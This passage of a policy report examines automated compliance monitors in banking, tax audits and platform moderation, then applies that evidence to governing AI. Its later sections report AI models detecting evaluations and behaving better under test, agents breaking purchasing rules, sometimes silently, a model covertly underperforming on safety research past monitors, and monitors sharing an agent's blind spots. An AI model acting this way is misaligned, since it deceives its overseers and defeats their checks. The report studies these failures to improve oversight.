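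The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to compliance monitors. How often reviewers follow the monitor would then matter. The large US banks surveyed in 2017 reported only about 4% of their money laundering alerts, so an alert alone did not determine the outcome. If a European bank bought a fraud score from a vendor and closed 95% of the accounts above a threshold, the score would probably count as the decision, even if an employee signed every closure.

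In a second ruling, in 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The court ruled that she had a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years. Handing over a formula is not enough, because few people could understand it.

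Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the press release on this ruling, adds that national law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved.

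The right is slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the woman an explanation, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what that explanation had to contain.

### Bank reports and tax audits

Both the EU and the United States ban telling customers about suspicious activity reports. The GDPR also lets governments restrict people's access to their data in order to prevent crime or protect tax revenue.

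Closing an account is separate from flagging it, and the bank must tell the customer about the closure. EU law gives consumers a right to a basic payment account. A bank that closes one must normally explain why two months in advance, but it can close the account immediately if the customer deliberately used it for crime. It can also withhold its reasons on grounds of national security or public policy. US federal law imposes no general duty on banks to explain why they close a deposit account. In both places, customers wrongly flagged by a monitor are among the least likely to get a useful explanation.

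Taxpayers are better off, because an audit cannot proceed far without their knowledge. In the United States, the IRS must explain a proposed tax bill, and the taxpayer can challenge it before an independent appeals office and in court. But the tax code allows the IRS to keep its selection standards secret if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Since 1974 the Tax Court has also generally refused to examine why the IRS issued a bill, as long as the taxpayer can dispute the amount.

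These rights offer little protection against a bad selection model. If an audit ends with no change, the taxpayer has no bill to appeal and so no occasion to question the model. The taxpayer has still spent time on the audit and perhaps paid an accountant, and normally gets no compensation for either. Most of the first completed audits in the IRS's partnership program ended with no change.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, might seem to fill these gaps, since it regulates "high-risk" AI and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on it. But it largely leaves out the monitors in the table:

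- Police AI can be high-risk, but under Recital 59 the rules for police should not apply to tax and customs authorities in administrative proceedings. The same goes for financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive bank reports, when they carry out administrative analysis.
- AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, with an exception for AI that detects financial fraud.
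- The list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation.

AI that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits is on the list, so a model like the Dutch childcare one would probably be covered today. But people affected by such systems will have to wait, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products.

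### What auditors found at the IRS

Government auditors can inspect the IRS's models, though taxpayers cannot. For its March 2026 report, GAO examined the agency's internal inventory of 126 AI uses. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from public reporting. GAO (2026) published details of 57 of the others in a supplement.

Even the internal inventory omitted several contracted AI tools that the IRS's criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases. Some of the officials responsible had not realized that the reporting rules covered contracted tools. The investigators also worried about revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses. GAO suggested describing sensitive tools only in general terms in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate one.

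Another entry combined uses that affect taxpayers differently. The IRS had developed a tool to help select returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to select returns for enforcement. The IRS saw no need for separate entries because the goals were similar, but GAO argued that each new setting can bring its own risks. For example, a tool that works for research might repeatedly send enforcement auditors to the same kind of honest taxpayer.

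The agency also had fewer people to check such things. Between January and May 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of the unit. The team that oversees the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff and suspended its quality reviews. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries, and over a quarter of all entries omitted the benefit the IRS expected from the tool. Officials also warned that fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer audits, and so less data for training and updating the models.

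GAO reviewed records, staffing and management and did not test whether the models' flags were right, so its findings are not evidence that the IRS audits the wrong people. But an agency cannot check the flags of a tool that its overseers do not know about. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy restored expert review for the uses with the greatest impact.

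### The Oversight Board on account bans

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews its moderation decisions. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Board's first decision on a permanent ban. Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the account posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and the Board agreed with the ban.

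The case was a poor test of wrongful bans, because Meta had chosen it and the ban was easy to defend. The Board received more relevant evidence in over 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had been falsely accused of posting child sexual exploitation content. Some reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Complaints like these cannot show how often bans are wrong. The Board could not review these bans individually either, because its rules do not let it hear appeals from users who lose their accounts.

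The Board found faults that did not depend on the comments. Meta listed five strikes on one page and ten on another as the point at which users might be barred from creating content for 30 days. On Instagram, the main penalty before a permanent ban was a temporary loss of live broadcasting, which is available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. The banned user had received this penalty ten times. A platform with so few intermediate penalties must either do very little or close the account, which makes a wrong flag more harmful.

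Meta also failed the journalist by not promptly reviewing either threat, and it acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The duty to reconsider therefore also matters to victims of violations that Meta misses, most of whom don't know anyone who works there.

The Board wants platforms to explain bans, disclose the role of automation and let users give written reasons when they appeal. It considers appeals ineffective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process" with the same information, and it wants human reviewers to prioritize borderline cases. It also wants platforms to publish the number of bans under each rule, broken down by region and language. Users in the EU already have a legal right to much of this, but elsewhere it depends on the company.

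Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these as principles, not formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. The Board has changed Meta's practice before. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company followed the Board's guidance on notifying users when it removes their posts after government reports. Nearly all users whose posts Meta restricts for violating local law now receive a notice.

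### Does disclosure help evaders?

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that explaining a flag also shows violators what to change to avoid being flagged. If making that change is easier than obeying the rule, each explanation will make the monitor miss more violations.

In the earlier example, the IRS flags a firm for deducting $900,000 for travel. The kind of explanation the EU court suggested might tell the firm that a deduction below $400,000 would have avoided the flag. An honest firm would then know which receipts to send, but a dishonest one could claim $390,000 for travel next year and move the rest to another line. Companies in Ecuador reacted in much the same way when the tax authority told them the exact revenue figure it had for them.

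Bank reports are also kept secret because a launderer who learns of an investigation can move the money or leave the country. This is a strong reason while the police are investigating, but a much weaker one once they have finished or if they never started.

Keeping an operator's methods secret also hides its errors. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality lasted for years partly because parents could not see it. Secrecy is also imperfect, since outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Nobody knows how much more evasion a given disclosure would cause, so an operator that refuses all disclosure is relying on a plausible but unmeasured effect.

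A bank could tell a customer which facts it relied on for a flag, such as a match with a name on a sanctions list, without revealing its thresholds. A customer who merely shares the name could then correct the mistake, while a launderer would learn little about how to avoid the next flag. This does not work while the existence of a report must stay secret, but it would work for many frozen payments and tax audits.

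**Confidential audits** let an independent expert examine the method without making it public. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires this when a company claims a trade secret, and GAO and TIGTA already do it at the IRS. Caputo proposes that US agencies keep a file on each important AI system, with its data, error rates, tests and changes. Courts could show confidential parts to the challenger's experts under an order not to disclose them. However, auditors can examine only what the agency has recorded, and the IRS did not record everything.

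**Publishing error rates** tells evaders almost nothing useful. Knowing that 40% of a bank's account closures were unjustified would not help anyone launder money. The DSA already requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but it does not specify a method, so a platform can report how many decisions it reversed instead of how many were wrong. It would be better to have independent reviewers check a random sample. With 400 closed accounts, they could estimate the share of unjustified closures to within about five percentage points. Publishing recall, the share of violations that are caught, is riskier because more people might try a kind of tax evasion if they knew that the authorities caught only 5% of it.

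**Disclosure after the event** could help people whose cases are closed. US banks must keep a copy of each suspicious activity report for five years. A law could require them to tell the customer about the report then, if the bank had closed the account and no investigation was open. The customer could then correct the record or seek compensation. Disclosure would come too late for a business that had failed without a bank account, and it could reveal a rule the bank still uses to flag activity. Legislators would also have to relax the banks' protection from lawsuits, or the customer would have no remedy.

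None of these measures ensures that the person who reviews a flag really considers it. To address this, Caputo proposes that agencies monitor how often each official overrides the AI and randomly audit officials' responses to its recommendations. An official who never disagrees, seems to disagree at random, or confirms flags faster than anyone could check them is probably not exercising judgment. In the most serious cases, officials would have to write down their reasons instead of clicking to approve.

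Override rates do not reveal the selection rule. But officials who know their target could reject a few flags just to meet it, so the random audits are the more important half of the proposal. Caputo's plan is for government agencies, but the same records would be useful for banks in the EU. Under the SCHUFA test, a court has to decide how strongly a bank relies on a score, and the share of flags that the bank's staff reject is some of the best evidence of that.

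## What the evidence implies for using AI to govern AI

AI companies already use AI to monitor their users for misuse. Regulators and auditors could use it to check the companies, though this is still mostly a proposal. Software can also check whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as buying supplies, follow the rules that apply to them. Some products now include such checks, but most public evidence on agents comes from experiments.

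### AI companies that monitor their users

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process much like a bank's. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag a conversation or account. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange in context and dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. Users can appeal a ban. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.

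The best figures on accuracy concern images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier flags 48% fewer images than the old one but finds roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300, so the share of correct flags would rise from 30% to about 58%. At one company that tested the new classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These two results are hard to compare because the 72% covers only high-confidence flags, and a company may need more than a correct flag to ban somebody.

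An abusive image is itself evidence of an offense, but a question about guns may not be, because a novelist and a future murderer can ask a chatbot the same one. OpenAI publishes no comparable error rates for conversations about violence. It does publish reports on misuse, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which describes a group of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank and reached a fairly small audience. These reports are useful evidence of how offenders operate, but because they describe operations that OpenAI caught, they can't be used to estimate how many it missed or how many innocent users it banned.

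### The Tumbler Ridge flag

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's head of global policy to Canada's AI minister, confirms that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact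 the police.

The monitor flagged the right person months in advance, and people read the flag. The failure was in how OpenAI responded. It banned her, but she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the account today. But the case came to light only because of the attack, so it can't establish on its own where the threshold should be. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked as alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

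Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 500 million users are planning an attack. The monitor and its reviewers flag 40 of them, along with one in every 100,000 innocent users, or about 5,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are planning an attack. If police could stop every attack they heard about, referring all 5,040 people would reduce expected harm as long as a missed attack is more than 125 times as bad as a wrongful referral. Many people would consider a school shooting that much worse. But police who find nothing in 125 cases for every real one may start to ignore the referrals, as Axelsson expected of staff who face constant false alarms.

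From July to September 2026, OpenAI sent law enforcement more than 200 referrals (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not disclose how many led to an arrest or how the total compared with earlier quarters. To support its policy, it linked to a report on a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, for example if they showed that ChatGPT had treated the exchange as fiction.

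OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures. The share of referrals in which police found a real threat would be especially useful. So would the results of an independent review of a random sample of flags that staff decided not to refer, because such a review could uncover mistakes like the one in June 2025.

The law requires banks to report suspicions, while Canada is still debating what to require of AI companies. Its Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) mentions no duty to tell the police. The bill was not yet law in late September, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after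 Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

If legislators add a duty to report but fine companies only for missed reports, they will probably encourage the excessive reporting that Takáts described at banks. A better law would require a written threshold for reporting, a deadline for human review and a record of the reasons for each decision, and would penalize companies that ignore their own procedure.

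### Rules for AI companies, and how AI could check them

Several US rules now produce material that an automated monitor could examine. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require these reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

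The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue for "automated compliance", in which AI does much of the work of complying with AI regulations. A model could draft incident reports or compare a company's published promises with its internal records. An auditor could use a model to read every test result instead of a sample.

Lower costs could also make companies more willing to comply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Suppose a company could pay €150,000 to redesign its product so that the law no longer applied. The redesign would save money if compliance cost €400,000, but not if AI cut that cost to €100,000.

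But AI can also help a company search for loopholes. In He's simulation, machine-readable rules led more firms to operate just inside the legal limit. Yew and colleagues call conduct of this sort "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, because it obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They describe three ways in which companies might do this under the AI Act:

- **Staying outside the law's scope.** A company could have a person approve each of an AI system's recommendations, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI under the Act. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.
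- **Claiming an exemption.** The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Japan used a research exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year.
- **Moving to a lighter category.** Chrysler designed a car so that it counted as a light truck under US environmental rules. To avoid an import tax on light trucks, it brought the vehicles in as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats.

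Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision of the AI Act has been documented so far, so these are predictions based on other industries. If they are right, better monitors of the same kind will not help much. A monitor that checks whether high-risk systems meet their legal duties has nothing to flag when a company has classified its system as something else. Even with perfect precision and recall against the text of the law, it could miss the harm the law was meant to prevent. An authority would also have to examine a sample of the systems that companies say are exempt, as the IRS has begun to do with partnerships that its model rated as free of risk.

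### Lessons from emissions tests

Companies can also comply during a test and behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and adjusted the engine to pollute less during them. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the legal term for such software, "defeat device", to AI. By his definition, a defeat device detects a test, secretly changes its behavior, and scores better in the test than in ordinary use. This excludes a chatbot that openly refuses a suspicious request, or one that simply does worse on unfamiliar questions.

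Ferrara's clearest example from a company is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version, different from the one it released to the public, to LMArena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, where it briefly ranked second. LMArena said Meta had interpreted its policy differently from what LMArena expected. It also published more than 2,000 of the chatbot comparisons and revised the policy.

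AI adds a difficulty that car regulators did not face. Ferrara argues that a model can learn during training to treat tests differently, without anyone having designed it to. In research he cites, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could often recognize an evaluation. Its score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one ordinary exchange, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This ability makes test results weaker evidence of how a model behaves with customers, though it does not prove that the model behaves differently when tested.

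Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the Volkswagen discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and US regulators acted on their findings. The equivalent for AI is to compare test results with a random sample of real use, while protecting users' privacy. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of test questions and 5% of similar questions from customers, an auditor should find out why. As with the mystery shoppers in Chile, the sample should not come from the people under inspection. AI could label far more of these exchanges than human auditors, but a company could still mislead it by choosing which ones to hand over.

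### Licenses that only compliant developers would want

A regulator could make it unprofitable for non-compliant developers to enter the market, instead of trying to catch them breaking a rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. A developer pays an entry fee and chooses a license, which sets how much it may earn for each possible test result. The regulator sets the terms so that a non-compliant developer expects to earn no more than the fee under any license, while a compliant developer expects a profit under at least one.

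Suppose a rule requires a model to handle more than 90% of cases correctly. The fee is $12.2 million, and the regulator draws 20 cases at random. The developer may earn $100 million if the model passes all 20 and nothing otherwise. These numbers are invented:

| Cases the model handles correctly | Chance of passing all 20 | Average result after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | −$11.0 million |
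| 90% | 12% | about zero |
| 95% | 36% | +$23.6 million |
| 99% | 82% | +$69.6 million |

The regulator does not need to inspect the model's design or know in advance who is compliant, because developers who know they fall short have no reason to apply. But a developer at 95% would lose its fee almost two-thirds of the time, and a small company might not survive the loss even if the license is profitable on average. Offering a choice of milder licenses could reduce this problem.

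Singh and colleagues prove that such a system can work perfectly only if every mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant. Suppose a rule requires more than 85% accuracy in both English and Spanish. One model scores 100% in English and 80% in Spanish, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each question to one of the two at random will average 90% in both languages and pass, without improving either model. The regulator could reject every result that such a mixture might produce, but then it would also reject a single model that scores 90% in both.

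This is a serious limitation because regulators often set checklists, and Singh and colleagues show that a checklist typically fails the condition even if each item on it passes. The proposal also assumes that developers know how compliant they are and respond rationally to expected profits. The test must also reflect real use, so a model that behaves better in tests than in real use would defeat the licenses too. Singh and colleagues have tried the method on synthetic and real data but not on an actual market.

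### AI agents that break purchasing rules

An AI agent differs from earlier software because its user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper funded by Microsoft, argues that this makes supervision after the event an ineffective way to manage risk. Responsibility is also spread among several companies, none of which has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, another company may have adapted the model, and the business using the agent knows its purpose. The paper proposes keeping that business primarily responsible and holding the others accountable for risks they helped to create.

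Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how agents handle a simple legal rule. Twelve language models each acted as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company, choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. For purchases over $1,000, a state regulation favored suppliers with an environmental certificate. The three uncertified suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100, while the two certified ones charged $5,200 and $5,800 and had slower delivery and lower quality. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine, and the pressure from managers and colleagues.

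Across these conditions, the least compliant model obeyed the rule 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%. When the prompt stated that the certificate was required and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the prompt also stated that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time.

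Becker's theory predicts the violations. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With a 20% chance of an audit, the expected fine would be $480, so breaking the rule would save $1,920 on average. A company that wants its agents to obey the law should therefore be careful about telling them how weakly the authorities enforce it.

In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. The other 4%, or about 240, were silent, meaning the agent did not mention the rule. The silent share ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% by model, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares. A model with a higher silent share can still commit fewer silent violations. For example, an agent that breaks the rule in 500 of 1,000 purchases, with 2% of its violations silent, commits ten silent violations. An agent that breaks it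 in 100 of 1,000, with 7% silent, commits seven.

The 96% is encouraging for monitoring agents by reading their reasoning, but it is not the recall of a monitor. An agent that complies may also mention the rule, so a monitor would still have to distinguish compliance from violation. Reed and colleagues also warn that a model's explanation need not reflect how it reached its decision. In this case, a monitor could more simply check whether the chosen supplier has the certificate, as the researchers did. This also catches violations that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention. Reading the reasoning is more valuable when the action alone does not show whether the agent broke a rule, for example when it rejects a job applicant.

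The study mostly covers models that companies can download and adapt, and excludes the strongest models of late 2026. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly failed to notice when its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without saying so.

### How far the comparison holds

Evidence from platforms, banks and tax offices applies to AI only as far as the conditions are similar. The table gives a judgment on five conditions, each compared with policing posts, payments and taxes:

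| Condition | Users of AI | AI companies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Harder for planned violence | Easier | Probably easier |
| Ground truth | Harder for intent, easier for images | Harder, except for paperwork | Easier for concrete rules |
| Ability to adapt | About the same | Harder | Harder |
| Capacity to act on flags | Harder if police must act | Mixed | Easier |
| Independence | Harder | Harder | Harder |

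How many of a monitor's flags are correct depends partly on the base rate of the conduct it looks for. People who plan a mass attack are far rarer than tax evaders or spammers, so most flags for violence will be wrong even if the monitor is excellent. There are only a few large AI companies, so an auditor can examine them all without a model to select which ones. In the purchasing experiment, AI agents broke the rule often enough that many flags would be correct, but the experiment was designed to tempt them, and the rate in ordinary use is unknown.

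It is easy to establish whether a company filed an incident report within 72 hours. Whether its model is safe is harder to settle than whether a taxpayer hid income, because there is no agreed measure of safety. Agents are easier to check when the rule is concrete. An operator can also run the same agent on the same task many times and change one detail, as Okamoto and colleagues did with the fine, whereas a tax authority can't make a taxpayer file last year's return again under a different audit rate.

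Users, companies and AI agents differ in how they can adapt to monitoring. A banned ChatGPT user can open another account, much as a banned Facebook user can. AI companies have more options. Fish vendors in Chile had to learn from visits what inspectors overlooked, but an AI company's lawyers can study a law before it takes effect and help design the product around it. The main concern with agents is that they may behave differently in tests. Identical copies of an agent also share weaknesses, so one flaw can affect thousands of businesses at once, though a single correction can also reach them all.

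**Capacity to act on flags.** An AI company can close an account in seconds, but it can't visit a suspect. In the Brazilian case, the information went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's justice ministry. Regulators have few AI companies to deal with, but each case may require scarce experts and years in court. The Indian trial found that accurate flags do little if the agency doesn't act on them effectively. AI agents are much easier to stop, because software can hold a purchase until somebody approves it. A wrong flag then causes a short delay instead of a closed account or a tax audit, so low precision is more tolerable for agents than almost anywhere else. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "a separate check" before the company's always-on agents act.

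**Independence.** AI companies, like banks, monitor customers who pay them, but unlike a bank's software, a chatbot can help a customer plan a crime. The Canadian Press cites a magazine report that ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. A company in that position has to decide whether to give the police a record that may be used against it. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay also have a conflict of interest, which grows if they rely on the audited company's own model for the audit.

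An agent and its monitor may also come from the same developer and make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations, 60 of them because it misreads a rule. A monitor that makes unrelated errors might catch 90. One that misreads the rule in the same way will miss those 60 and, if it catches 90% of the others, find only 36. Using another developer's model would help, although models trained on similar text may still share some errors. A regulator could measure the overlap by giving both systems the same secret cases with known answers and counting the ones both get wrong.
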